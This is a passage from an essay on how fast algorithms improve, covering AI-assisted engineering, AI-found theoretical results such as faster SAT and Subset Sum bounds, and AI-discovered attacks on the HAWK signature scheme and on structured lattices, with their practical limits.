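Acceleration could also start and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt" and give two reasons to expect one. First, AI may improve one part of the process much faster than the others. Suppose training has two 50-hour stages and AI makes one a hundred times faster. The total falls to 50.5 hours, and further work on the fast stage can save at most another half hour. Second, some parts are already close to a limit, as multigrid is on the Poisson equation. A program that already uses half of a chip's full speed can gain at most a factor of two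 from better use of the chip.

### Research done by AI

All the estimates of r come from research that people did, mostly without much help from AI. By 2026 AI systems were doing a good deal of algorithm research, so the old rates may no longer hold. Separating faster engineering of known methods from the invention of new ones helps show what has changed.

Engineering alone can bring large speedups. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes a simulation that became about a hundred times faster after three days of rewriting it in a faster programming language and tweaking it. AI agents can now do much of this work. Most of the AI-written SAT solvers that beat general ones used methods already in the literature, and *Is RSA broken?* describes the 2026 factoring records as "faster engineering, not a math break". DeepMind's result on RSA keys goes further than faster engineering, since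 it reduced the work needed to attack keys in bulk.

If AI shortens delays like the one that held back the dual simplex method, progress should speed up for a while. Users could receive decades of unused ideas within a few years, much as CPLEX users did with version 6.5. But the supply of unused ideas is limited, and a speedup that came from using them would not show that anyone is finding new ones faster.

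Separate evidence suggests that new ideas are arriving faster, at least in theoretical work. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that an unreleased OpenAI model had produced by early October. About eight of them concern faster exact algorithms, for problems from multiplying matrices to scheduling jobs on three machines. Sherry and Thompson's 113 families averaged about two improvements a year between 1940 and 2019, though the comparison is rough because the two lists cover different problems.

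Few of these results would help anyone solve a problem today. Subset Sum is the problem of deciding whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. The new method takes about 2^(0.49n) steps, while the classic one from 1974 takes about 2^(0.5n). The new method takes a tenth as many steps only when n reaches about 332, and it then needs around 2^163 steps, which no computer could finish. For matrix multiplication, the exponent fell from about 2.37 to 2.25. Even ignoring constant factors, that makes multiplication only about five times faster for matrices with a million rows and columns.

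The new SAT algorithms are an extreme case. They apply to formulas in which each clause has three conditions, and they refute the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which held that the work needed to solve the hardest of these formulas must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic reports that its model found the core algorithm without human input. Szeider, who co-wrote the Time Leap Challenge, calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's version tries every combination of variable values unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so on any formula that fits in a computer the algorithm is far slower than a solver from the 1990s.

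Anthropic's attack on HAWK is the clearest example of a new result that mattered at realistic sizes. HAWK was a proposed US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. Its security depended on a hidden rotation of a *lattice*, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK had already survived two years of expert review. Ivezic reports that the designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

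Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the work of an attack. If halving the strength means going from 128 bits to 64, the work falls by a factor of 2^64, or about 18 billion billion. That would easily count as a jump, although nobody can confirm it by timing the old attack because it would take too long to finish. HAWK had not been deployed, so no users were at risk.

The lattice result that followed in November is more important in theory but less useful in practice. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that unreleased Claude models found it. The result is a quantum algorithm that attacks *structured* lattices, which are built from several blocks with a repeating pattern. The pattern makes encryption more efficient, but it also gives an attacker something to exploit. Two US standards depend on such lattices. *Answering your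 questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that one of them, ML-KEM, already protects connections in most web browsers.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time. For k blocks of size n, and leaving out smaller factors, it is

n^(poly(k) log n),

where poly(k) is some fixed polynomial in k. The best earlier attacks take exponential time, so doubling n roughly squares their work. With the new attack, going from n = 256 to n = 512 raises the exponent by only about 27 percent.

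At the sizes people use, however, the new attack is much slower than the old ones. ML-KEM has blocks of size n = 256, for which n^(log n) is 2^64 if the logarithm is in base 2. CIRG estimates that even 2^1,000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version with this attack, so the multiplier in the exponent must be more than about 15. The standards also become stronger by adding blocks while n stays at 256, and the new attack has no advantage against that kind of increase. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an update in which Aaronson says that the work grows exponentially with a polynomial in the number of blocks, so the practical effect may depend strongly on whether somebody can reduce that growth.

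This is not a jump by the definition used for the other series, because it did not reduce the work needed for any computation that people want to do. It could still lead to one. Aaronson notes that researchers often improve bad constants, and CIRG expects improvements to this attack in the near future. The number field sieve took seven years to go from a promising formula to a factoring record. CIRG's members used AI models to help optimise the lattice attack before publishing their assessment, so this time work on improving the formula began within two weeks.
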